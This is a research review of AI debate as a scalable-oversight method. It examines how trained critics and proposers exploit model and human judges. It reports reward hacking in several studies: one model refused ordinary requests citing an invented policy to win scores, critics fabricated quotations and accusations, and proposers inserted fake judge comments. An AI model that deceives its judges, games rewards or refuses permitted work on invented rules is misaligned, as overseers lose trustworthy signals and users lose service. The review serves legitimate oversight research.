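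Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment used this method in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged every pair. From these judgments, the researchers could calculate how often the selected solution was right when the program chose the proposer's best of *n* solutions and the critic's best of *m* critiques. The main results cover 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, chosen because Sonnet usually got them wrong.

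Selecting solutions with the judge alone lowered accuracy on the programming and proof questions while the proposer's win rate rose. On the puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 points. Adding a critic largely prevented the declines. Letting the proposer answer the critic in a further round helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs. To check whether debate helped only by adding text, Arcadia Alignment also gave proposers without critics a larger thinking budget. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on proofs.

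Choosing the strongest critiques was barely better than using an ordinary one, which seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that a critic has to learn alongside the proposer. But the two experiments put very different pressure on the critic. With best-of-*n*, the proposer can't learn from one question what the critic will miss on the next. During training it can, so a critic that doesn't learn becomes another fixed target to exploit. Arcadia Alignment itself suggests that stronger critics might matter only once the proposer starts to exploit the ordinary one. The sample was also too small to detect a modest benefit, and the debaters worked without hidden reasoning, so critics sometimes raised several false objections before finding a real flaw.

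### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a more careful judge makes a critic unnecessary, using general writing tasks without debate. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, a stronger model stood in for people. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b filled this role, scoring responses from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict its scores, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning, and then supplied rewards for training other models.

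Training led to reward hacking with every judge that scored without reasoning first. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the hacking and let scores peak higher, but they did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. When the judges reasoned first, the trained models' scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, so training appeared to succeed.

Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that one of these models, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b as well. It refused ordinary requests, cited an invented policy that forbade them, and added a note praising its own refusal. The researchers rewrote the scoring instructions to warn against this pattern, but the model still deceived gpt-oss-120b. It also deceived GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on a separate benchmark, where GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0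 Flash about 90% of the time. Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might stop applying once models could manipulate a judge, as this 8-billion-parameter model did.

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary responses did not predict whether it would resist hacking during training. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a judge that scored immediately using written criteria reached 89.7, and one that reasoned before scoring reached 89.3. Models trained against the first judge obviously hacked it, while models trained against the second kept earning higher scores from gpt-oss-120b. The few responses on which judges differ hardly affect average agreement, but training can make such responses common.

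Kenton and colleagues suggest testing debate on tasks with no answer key by using a more powerful model, kept out of training, in place of known answers. But in Liu and colleagues' experiment, a model in that role gave its highest scores to responses that people would reject at a glance.

### The three kinds of judge under pressure

Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong enough optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. The three kinds of judge differ in their flaws and in how quickly training can find them.

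| Judge | Errors that training can exploit | What slows the process |
|---|---|---|
| Live human judge | Mistakes that many people make in the same way | The number of verdicts people can give |
| Trained judge | Shared human mistakes, plus the model's failures to predict people | Little, once the model is trained |
| Fixed judge | The model's own biases and gaps in knowledge | Little |

A fixed judge has weaknesses that people may not share, and the proposer can test them through hundreds of thousands of easily obtained verdicts. Some fixed judges also give training little useful information from the start. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael recalled that the model judge in an earlier consultancy study accepted what the lone AI argued about 90% of the time. When a judge accepts nearly everything, the proposer learns from the small differences that remain in its verdicts,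 whether or not those differences are related to the truth.

Replacing the learned judge with a new one during training should reduce errors in predicting human judgments. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, a model that moves the same total distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each, ends with quality higher by β*d* log *k* than it would with a single reward model. They derived this result by assuming that the formula's coefficients, α and β, stay the same throughout, and did not test it. Each new judge would still inherit the mistakes that human judges share.

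A trained judge tends to average out people's random mistakes, and these mistakes also do little harm when live judges supply the rewards. If people reject one good answer in ten at random, they lower the average reward equally for all good answers and don't change their ranking. The harm again comes from mistakes that people share.

Slow feedback delays the discovery of those mistakes. In the worked example, judges accept 90% of correct answers and 10% of plainly wrong ones, so one or two verdicts are enough to suggest that plainly wrong answers do badly. Judges accept 99% of convincing errors, and distinguishing that rate from 90% takes about 50 verdicts on each kind of answer if the difference must be twice its standard error. Only one answer in 50 is a convincing error at first, so collecting 50 verdicts on them takes about 2,500 in total. A run that ended after a few hundred human verdicts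 could remove most plain errors but stop before the proposer had learned to prefer convincing ones. The run costed earlier, with 128,000 verdicts, would include about 2,560 on convincing errors even if they never became more common. This assumes that the convincing errors share something the proposer can learn.

Training does amplify people's mistakes in practice. Gao and colleagues could not observe this because they used a model in place of human labellers, but they cite a well-known case in which a simulated robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured the effect for language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). After ordinary RLHF, without debate, people's error rate in judging a model's answers to questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than guessing, and their error rate in judging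 its programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. People approved of more outputs, although the outputs were not necessarily more correct. When the researchers trained models on a reward without the same flaws, their wrong answers misled people far less often.

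## Persuasive styles that win verdicts

Debate training makes any feature of an argument more common if it raises the chance of winning, whether or not it helps the judge find the truth. A critic may win more often by pointing out a real algebra mistake or by writing in capital letters. Training reinforces both habits in the same way, because it depends only on the rewards.

### How a style takes over

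Suppose a critic writes emphatically in 5% of its critiques, and an emphatic critique makes the judge 10 percentage points more likely to reject a solution, whether or not it is correct. By the formula for the best policy under a penalty of strength *b*, training multiplies the odds of an emphatic critique by *e*^(0.1/*b*) for correct and incorrect solutions alike. Emphatic critiques rise from 5% to 28% with *b* = 0.05, and to 89% with *b* = 0.02.

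Instructions don't reliably prevent this. In experiments at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues prompted the critic either to act as an honest broker, confirming correct solutions and raising only errors that changed the answer, or to give the strongest evidence against the solution. Critics trained with either prompt ended up arguing the same way. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, because every vote for the proposer lowered its reward.

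Proposers learn persuasive styles even without an opponent. In the runs where the judge read only the solution, the proposer learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

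Winning answers can also look ordinary. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems against fixed judges, with no critic. In one solution that a judge accepted, every step was correct except the last, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. In one set of runs, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were about as long as those that didn't. A filter for capital letters or excessive length would miss answers like these.

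### A critic that attacked everything

In a 2026 research update, Wells, Velja and colleagues reported the clearest case of a critic exploiting its judge. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, as both proposer and critic on the harder questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. Llama 3.1 8B served as a weak fixed judge in some runs, and the debaters' own starting model served as a stronger one in others. Each training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 questions.

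The team tried two debate formats. In the short format, the proposer gave a solution, the critic attacked it, and the judge decided. In the long format, the proposer replied to the attack and the critic responded again before the judge decided. For comparison, the team trained one proposer with the judge but no critic, and another with RLVR.

Answer accuracy on held-out questions rose under all four methods with either judge. With the weak judge, both debate formats did better than the lone proposer and worse than RLVR. With the stronger judge, the results were too close to rank the methods. That judge could already tell nearly all correct solutions from wrong ones when training began, so a critic could add little.

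Judges' verdicts became less accurate even as the answers improved. In the long format with the weak judge, accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The stronger judge showed the same trend, but it was slower and smaller.

The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language without identifying a real error. In the long format, it also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then attack the solution in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer answer.

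Wells and colleagues blame the protocol more than the particular models. The critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution, nothing rewards it for honesty, and it speaks last. They suggest penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that an attack is baseless, or having both sides submit their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would make the protocol sound or just lead to subtler tricks.

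### Why the answers improved anyway

A proposer's answers can improve as long as the judge still accepts correct ones more often than wrong ones, as in the earlier worked example. Suppose 80% of the answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 86%. The critic then learns to bluster, and the acceptance rates fall to 30% for correct answers and 10% for wrong ones. Judge accuracy drops to 42%, worse than tossing a coin. But a correct answer still receives 0.2 more reward on average than a wrong one, so the proposer keeps learning to answer correctly.

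Bluster slows the proposer's learning. The advantage of a correct answer has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.2, while individual verdicts vary as much as before, so detecting the advantage takes about nine times as many verdicts. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected every answer, the advantage would disappear and the proposer would have nothing to learn from.

The rise in answer accuracy is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. The results come from one random seed. Wells and colleagues acknowledge that they hoped for a positive result, spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the lone proposer, and did not test a fixed critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model had already largely mastered these questions, and that a 768-token limit on its reasoning had artificially weakened it. Part of the gain could therefore come from the model learning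 to work within that limit. The evidence about the critic's behaviour is stronger, because the behaviour appeared with both judges and the transcripts show how the critic won.

### Word limits at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's critic did more damage in preliminary runs that had no limit on visible length. Its critiques grew much longer, and it won on almost every question. The judge favoured longer text, as untrained model judges often do. Kenton and colleagues write in their own commentary on the work that answer accuracy collapsed, which is roughly what one would expect from the example above when a judge rejects nearly everything.

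The researchers then told the critic to write at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. It could still reason privately at any length. Training was stable and reached similar peak accuracy under all three limits. These are the runs in which debate outperformed RLAIF.

Under the limits, the critic made both good and bad arguments. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped and claims it had not justified, and these criticisms convinced the judge. It also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, which sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority. With 150 words, it became more aggressive, used bold type and occasionally dominated the debate, though answer accuracy held steady. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading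 the question.

Kenton and colleagues accept that the word limits may keep out substantive criticism and so let subtle flaws through. A critic can point out a wrong sum in 50 words but may need several hundred to explain why a subtle argument fails. Kenton and colleagues also think that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless something restrains the players.

Longer turn limits may partly explain why the critic in Wells and colleagues' runs got away with so much. Their limit of 768 tokens per turn allows about 575 words, at three-quarters of a word per token, which is nearly four times DeepMind's highest limit. But the models, questions and judges also differed, so a direct test would have to vary only the limit.

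### Does the critic's honesty matter?

Kenton and colleagues defend a lying critic on the grounds that developers keep only the proposer's first answer. They also suggest that the critic's advantage of reading the solution before choosing its attack can be useful, because the proposer then has to write something convincing enough to survive any attack. The proposer's behaviour gives this some support. In debate, it did not develop the tricks seen in the runs without a critic, although it still relied on shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

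The deployed proposer and the discarded critic are the same model, so throwing away the critic's text doesn't remove the updates that made the model better at writing it. Kenton and colleagues want accurate rewards partly because a model that earns reward by getting around its users' intentions may become generally willing to do so. Rewarding the same weights for fabricated quotations seems to carry the same risk. Training two separate models would avoid this, but would double the memory needed for the weights.

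Neither team has established whether this worry is justified. Both measured accuracy on mathematics problems, but neither reported whether the trained model had become less honest on other tasks. Kenton and colleagues list effects on deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) among the subjects for future work.

### Rhetoric and human judges

All the judges in these training runs were language models, so people might see through the same tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu and colleagues tested human judges. They instructed a model to argue in styles designed to exploit known weaknesses in human judgement, rather than training debaters.

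The debates were about four detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the original story had believed guilty. Each side spoke three times, first to describe the case, then to accuse its suspect, and finally to rebut the other side. The judges never saw the stories.

The researchers wrote one ordinary debate for each story, then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four styles:

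- Anchoring kept returning to an early fact as the standard against which to weigh everything else.
- Jargon dressed ordinary evidence in legal or forensic language.
- Fallacy built the case on a faulty pattern of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- Verbosity made the argument longer by adding a further reason and supporting facts.

The researchers applied every style to each side of each story, in two versions, which gave 64 manipulated debates alongside 4 ordinary ones. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

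Since the manipulation sometimes helped the culprit's accuser and sometimes the other side, the researchers could separate its effect from the effect of being right. They fitted a model in which the probability of choosing the first speaker is σ(α + β*X*), where *X* is 1 if the first speaker used the manipulated style, −1 if the second did, and 0 if neither did. As before, σ turns a number into a probability. The average shift toward the manipulated side is

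$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(\alpha+\beta) - \sigma(\alpha-\beta)\big]$$

The estimate was 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2 (*p* = 0.002). This estimate includes a factor of one half, so moving the manipulation from one side to the other changes a side's chance of winning by about 17 points.

| Style | Shift toward the manipulated side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
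| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacy | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

No single style had a statistically significant effect, and the differences between styles were well within chance. The study is therefore evidence that the four manipulations as a group swayed people, but it does not support ranking them.

The effect is probably larger than it would be for ordinary rhetoric because of how the researchers chose the debates. Six language models first judged every manipulated debate. The researchers kept a debate only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. This procedure is somewhat relevant to debate training, which also selects arguments that move a model judge. But people never saw the rejected versions, so the study doesn't show whether arguments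 that move models are especially good at moving people.

The verbose side gave an extra relevant reason, and judges weren't necessarily wrong to give it some weight. More importantly, the researchers left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out the manipulation. In a real debate, it would have a strong incentive to do so.

There is weak evidence that this would help. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else (*p* = 0.014). Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, or people who already disbelieved a speaker may have been more likely to call that speaker biased. The questions about bias came after the verdict, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

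Speaking order seemed to matter even more than style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, so these figures compare two different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been easier.

### One judge's taste or persuasion in general?

A debater that learns to win undeserved verdicts may have found a quirk of one judge model, or it may have become more persuasive to almost anyone. Replacing the judge would fix only the first problem.

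Researchers could tell these apart by saving copies of the debaters at several points in training and showing their debates to judges not used in training, including people. A rising win rate with new judges would not prove general persuasion, because the proposer's answers may also have become more accurate. The useful measures are how often each judge accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. Suppose the training judge's rate of rejecting correct answers rises from 10% to 70%, while a new judge's rises from 10% to 25%. Then about a quarter of the critic's undeserved gain has carried over to the new judge.

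Agreement between judges before training provides a baseline. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), seven models each judged a tournament between the same four untrained debaters. Six ranked the debaters identically, and the weakest judge failed to distinguish between the debaters. If judges agreed this closely before training but disagreed about the trained debaters, that would point to overfitting. Close agreement after training would be harder to interpret, since the judges might share a weakness.

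Arnesen and colleagues came closest to running the test when they compared GPT-4o's verdicts on their trained debaters with those of the training judge. But both judges were OpenAI models, and no people took part. The judges' agreement about which debaters were stronger also doesn't show how many of the training judge's wrong verdicts GPT-4o repeated.

The evidence that learned persuasion carries over to other judges is stronger for models trained without a critic. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), self-play against a model judge raised the share of answers the judge accepted on a school mathematics test from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The paper also describes a blind spot shared by judges of different model families and sizes. Earlier, Liu, Yu and colleagues produced a model whose tricks also fooled GPT-4.1, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that ordinary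 RLHF made people worse at spotting wrong answers.

The reinforcement-learning experiments with a critic still seem to lack a test with new judges. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Wells and colleagues report how such judges, human or model, responded to their trained debaters. Wells and colleagues already had two judges and could have shown each one the debates from the runs that used the other.

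A small version with human judges would cost much less than having people judge a whole training run. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful rejections from 30% to 45% requires about 160 verdicts on correct answers at each of two points in training. At the $4.50 that Liu and colleagues paid per participant, those 320 verdicts would cost $1,440. Recruiting people who can follow competition mathematics might cost more.

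## Changing the judge's strength relative to the debaters

Wells and colleagues' critic damaged the weaker of their two judges sooner and more severely. Researchers have made judges weaker than the debaters in three ways, and judges can respond to debate quite differently depending on how they are weak.

### Three ways to make a judge weak

The first experiments, such as the QuALITY debates, hid information from a judge who could otherwise be as capable as the debaters. Later researchers gave the judge all the information but used a smaller or older model. Researchers can also keep the same judge model but stop it from reasoning at length before it gives a verdict.

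Suppose a proposer claims that 360 has 20 positive divisors. If the judge hasn't seen the number, the critic can help by quoting it. If the judge doesn't know how to count divisors, the critic has to explain that 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, and that choosing how many 2s, 3s and 5s to include gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 divisors. The judge must then decide whether to believe this method. If the judge knows the method but has no room to work, the critic only needs to give it a short multiplication to check.

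The gap between judge and debaters is probably easiest to bridge when it consists of hidden information, because a program can confirm that a quotation is genuine. Few steps in an argument can be checked this way. The effect of a stronger judge also depends on the gap. A stronger model still has no access to a story it hasn't been given, so it depends on the debaters as much as before, though it may interpret their arguments better. If it has access to the whole problem, it may no longer depend on them.

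### The first broad comparison

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reported the first test across many kinds of task. It sampled 128 questions from each of nine sets of two-choice questions. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. Five covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, with nothing hidden from the judge, and one combined text with images. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides, and four models served as judges, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5.

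Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. The researchers considered this a low bar, since the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A harder test is whether judges are more accurate with a debate than when they answer the question alone.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, text questions with nothing hidden |
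|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Every judge did better with the hidden article than with a debate. So even when information was hidden from the judge, debate was only a partial substitute for reading the source.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues thought Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters when nothing was hidden from it. They therefore considered the middle two judges the best guide to supervision by a weaker judge. Those two showed little or no benefit. With this many comparisons, a single *p*-value of 0.037 is weak evidence.

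In other cases, the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how a proposer behaves in training. In consultancy, judges tended to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing wrong choices, but they also rejected more correct ones. Overall accuracy can hide this difference. The model chose correctly on 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, so a judge that accepted every choice would be 84% accurate while giving right and wrong answers the same reward.

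Two other results make it harder to rank judges on a single scale of strength. Asking judges to reason before answering either made no clear difference or lowered their accuracy, perhaps because they relied on their own weaker reasoning and ignored the debaters'. So limiting a judge's reasoning doesn't always make it a worse judge. More persuasive debaters also raised judge accuracy slightly when the article was hidden, but the pattern was less clear when judges could see it.

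### Better judges of hidden stories

Khan and colleagues had three models judge the same matches between debaters of varying skill. They summarised each debater's persuasiveness as an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first is expected to win with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

A debater with a 400-point lead should therefore win about 91% of the time.

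GPT-4-Turbo was a more accurate judge than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo at every level of debater skill. Stronger judges also spread the debaters' ratings further apart. A judge that guessed at random would give all debaters about the same rating, so a wide spread suggests that the judge responds to differences between arguments.

To measure how much of the missing information debate replaced, the researchers calculated

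$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{accuracy with debate} - \text{accuracy without help}}{\text{accuracy with the story} - \text{accuracy without help}}$$

Debate had a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 60%. On this measure, its advantage over consultancy grew as the judge became more capable. As a judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo remained accurate.

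When the judge can't see the story, debate helps stronger judges more than weaker ones. Experiments in which the judge can see the whole problem suggest the reverse.

### When the critic is a better classifier than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. The judge saw the problem and the proposer's complete solution. A critic, running on the same model as the proposer, then said whether it agreed with the solution and why, and the two sides exchanged two rounds of speeches. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The researchers didn't assign answers to defend or train any of the models.

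They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal importance to recognising correct and wrong answers. With *TP*, *FP*, *TN* and *FN* defined as in the earlier table of verdicts, it is

$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} + \frac{2\,TN}{2\,TN + FP + FN}\right)$$

The judge in that table, which accepted 45 of 50 correct answers and 20 of 50 wrong ones, has a macro-F1 of about 0.74. If 74% of a proposer's answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.43.

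The team tested five pairs of models. The solving gap in the table below is the difference between how often the debater and the judge solve the problems alone. The critic's lead is its macro-F1 at classifying solutions minus the macro-F1 of a judge that reads only the solution, calculated here from the published counts. The last column is the gain from replacing consultancy with debate. All differences are in percentage points.

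| Debater and judge | Task | Solving gap | Critic's lead | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 8.5 | +19 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 8.7 | −6 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 13.2 | +1 | −0.2 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 31.7 | +12 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 50.0 | +16 | +14.0 |

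Debate helped the three pairs in which the critic was clearly the better classifier. For the other two, the data rule out a gain of more than about 3 to 5 points, but not a smaller one. The solving gap is much less predictive of whether debate helps, since it was almost the same for the first two pairs and debate helped only one of them.

Where debate helped, it mainly led judges to accept fewer wrong solutions. The share of verdicts that accepted a wrong solution fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share that rejected a correct one changed little. In training, reducing wrongful acceptances is more valuable than reducing wrongful rejections.

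The second condition is that the judge checks what the critic says. In one problem, the task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. That sum can't be smaller than 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only values below *n*. Without a critique, the judge ran the supplied examples and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tested the program with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, found that it built a tree with a sum of 5, and rejected it.

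The gpt-oss judge did the opposite on another problem. The critic correctly warned that the program failed when *n* = 0. The judge falsely claimed in a table that the program had a special case for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' correct verdicts for signs of independent checking. In the three successful pairs, judges checked independently in 78% to 100% of the sampled verdicts, depending on the format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, and the rate for Qwen3-4B also fell with a critic. No person verified Opus's labels, so the large drops are more reliable than the exact percentages.

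Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show how much each contributes. In the gpt-oss pair, paying more attention to the critic might have lowered the judge's score, because the judge scored 0.79 by reading solutions alone, while the critic's assessments scored about 0.73. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule.

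### Replacing the judge on the same debates

To isolate the effect of judge strength, Elasky and colleagues kept the solutions and arguments in Qwen3.5-122B's programming transcripts and replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model.

| What the judge reads | Macro-F1, 35B judge | Macro-F1, 122B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Solution and the critic's first assessment | 0.846 | 0.847 |
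| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 0.140 to 0.033 with the stronger judge, entirely because that judge did better without a critic. With a critic, the two judges were almost equally accurate, and both came close to the critic's score of about 0.86. The critic's accuracy seems to limit the judge's accuracy once the judge can follow a good critic.

Although debate's lead shrank, the 35B judge with a critic still did better than the 122B judge without one. When choosing a reward, the final score matters more than the size of the improvement.

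Part of debate's original lead over consultancy came from the judge's instructions. The first prompt told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example themselves. A simpler prompt raised the 35B judge's consultancy score to 0.774 and reduced debate's lead to 0.073. With the 122B judge and the simpler prompt, the lead was 0.019, which could be due to chance. But the simpler prompt made the gpt-oss judge worse, partly because the judge made more formatting errors in its verdicts. A judge's effective strength therefore depends on its prompt as well as its size, and the best prompt may differ between models.

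Extra text doesn't explain the gain from a critic either. For the same pair, the team tried a second consultant that wrote and defended its own solution. This used roughly as much compute as debate but raised macro-F1 by only 0.021 over ordinary consultancy, which could again be due to chance.

Rebuttals didn't measurably improve the judges' verdicts. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Leaving rebuttals out of the Qwen3.5-122B debates reduced the estimated cost from about 6 cents to 2 cents per problem. Rebuttals did change some of the Qwen3-4B judge's verdicts, 104 from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but its macro-F1 didn't improve.

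### A weakened judge during training

Rebuttals looked much more useful in Google DeepMind's 2026 training runs. Kenton and colleagues weakened their usual judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. They then trained a proposer alone, a proposer with a critic, and a proposer with a critic it could answer.

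The lone proposer learned to hack this judge faster than it had hacked the normal one. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. Answer accuracy was also lowest for the lone proposer, higher with a critic, and highest with a rebuttal. With both a critic and a rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been under the normal judge with only a critic.

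The weakened judge with a rebuttal still had a lower MCC than the normal judge with a critic, but both MCCs declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast the MCC declines may matter more for keeping answers accurate than how high it is, although a low MCC slows learning. This fits the earlier worked example, where a proposer kept learning from a poor judge as long as correct answers still earned more on average than wrong ones.

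The transcripts are less reassuring, because they show the critic easily swaying the weakened judge with invented quotations and false accusations. When proposers could reply, they used bold type, capital letters and accusations of their own. The judge focused more on mathematical details in these debates, but some of the benefit may have come from each speaker's aggression offsetting the other's.

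The researchers also told both debaters to mislead the weakened judge. Peak answer accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate, although the judge's verdicts were worse. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, but the proposer again learned to solve the problems.

### Why rebuttals helped in one experiment

The critics in the two studies had different incentives. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer, told it that both could win, and never trained it to change verdicts. Qwen3.5-122B rejected a correct solution in only 3.5% of the programming debates, so the proposer had few false accusations to rebut. In the runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic earned more whenever the judge rejected a solution, and it learned to bluff. A proposer who can reply can tell the judge when a quotation is made up.

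The judge's strength also mattered. In preliminary runs with their normal judge, Kenton and colleagues found that adding a rebuttal did not help. That judge could reason through the solution and the critique on its own, and its verdicts were already reliable.

The two experiments also measured different things. Elasky and colleagues tested whether rebuttals improve verdicts on debates between untrained models, and they point out that speeches that don't improve verdicts could still be useful in training. A rebuttal may change which solutions and critiques the debaters learn to write, even if removing it from any single transcript would not change the verdict.

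Researchers could separate these explanations by saving copies of the debaters early and late in training, then showing both judges their debates with and without rebuttals. If rebuttals helped the weakened judge only in the late debates, learned bluffing would be the likely cause. If they helped just as much in the early debates, the judge's weakness would explain more of the benefit.

### An Elo model of the strength gap

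Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight changes as the gap grows. They treated it as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger adversary. Each player has a general Elo rating, *g*, and a separate rating, *s*, for its skill at the particular oversight game. The second depends on the first as follows:

$$s(g) = \begin{cases} s_{\text{low}} & g \le g_1 \\[4pt] s_{\text{low}} + (s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}})\,\dfrac{g - g_1}{g_2 - g_1} & g_1 < g < g_2 \\[4pt] s_{\text{high}} & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

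A player whose general ability is below *g*₁ can't do the task at all, so small improvements in ability make no difference. A player above *g*₂ already does the task as well as possible. Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, skill at the task rises linearly with general ability, and the difference between the two players' skill ratings determines who is likely to win.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" fitted this model to debate and three other games, then studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. With a 400-point Elo gap in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% when looking for hidden backdoors in code, and 9.4% in a wargame. A player rated 400 Elo points below an opponent normally wins about 9% of the time, so a gap in general ability reduced the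 overseer's chances much less in debate than in the other games. But even in debate, oversight failed almost half of the time, which is far from safe, and success rates fell further with stronger systems.

In nested oversight, smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but more of them have to succeed. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point skill advantage over an equally capable adversary, and this advantage shrinks by one point for each point by which the adversary leads in general ability. Crossing a 400-point gap in one step then succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. Four steps of 100 points all succeed only 52% of the time, so an intermediate step size works best.

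### Does debate help most at an intermediate gap?

The 2024 results suggest that debate adds most when the judge is weaker than the debaters but still able to follow them. Elasky and colleagues' two conditions show why this might happen. If a judge is right with probability *j* on its own, a critic is right with probability *c*, and the judge adopts the critic's assessment a fraction *w* of the time, independently of who is right, then

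$$\text{gain from the critic} = w\,(c - j)$$

Suppose the critic is right 90% of the time. A very weak judge might be right 55% of the time alone and use the critic's assessment only 5% of the time, which would raise its accuracy by about 2 percentage points. A better judge, who is right 70% of the time alone and uses the assessment 60% of the time, gains 12 points. A judge almost as good as the critic, who is right 88% of the time alone and uses the assessment 95% of the time, again gains about 2 points. The middle judge gains the most, but the best judge still has the highest final accuracy.

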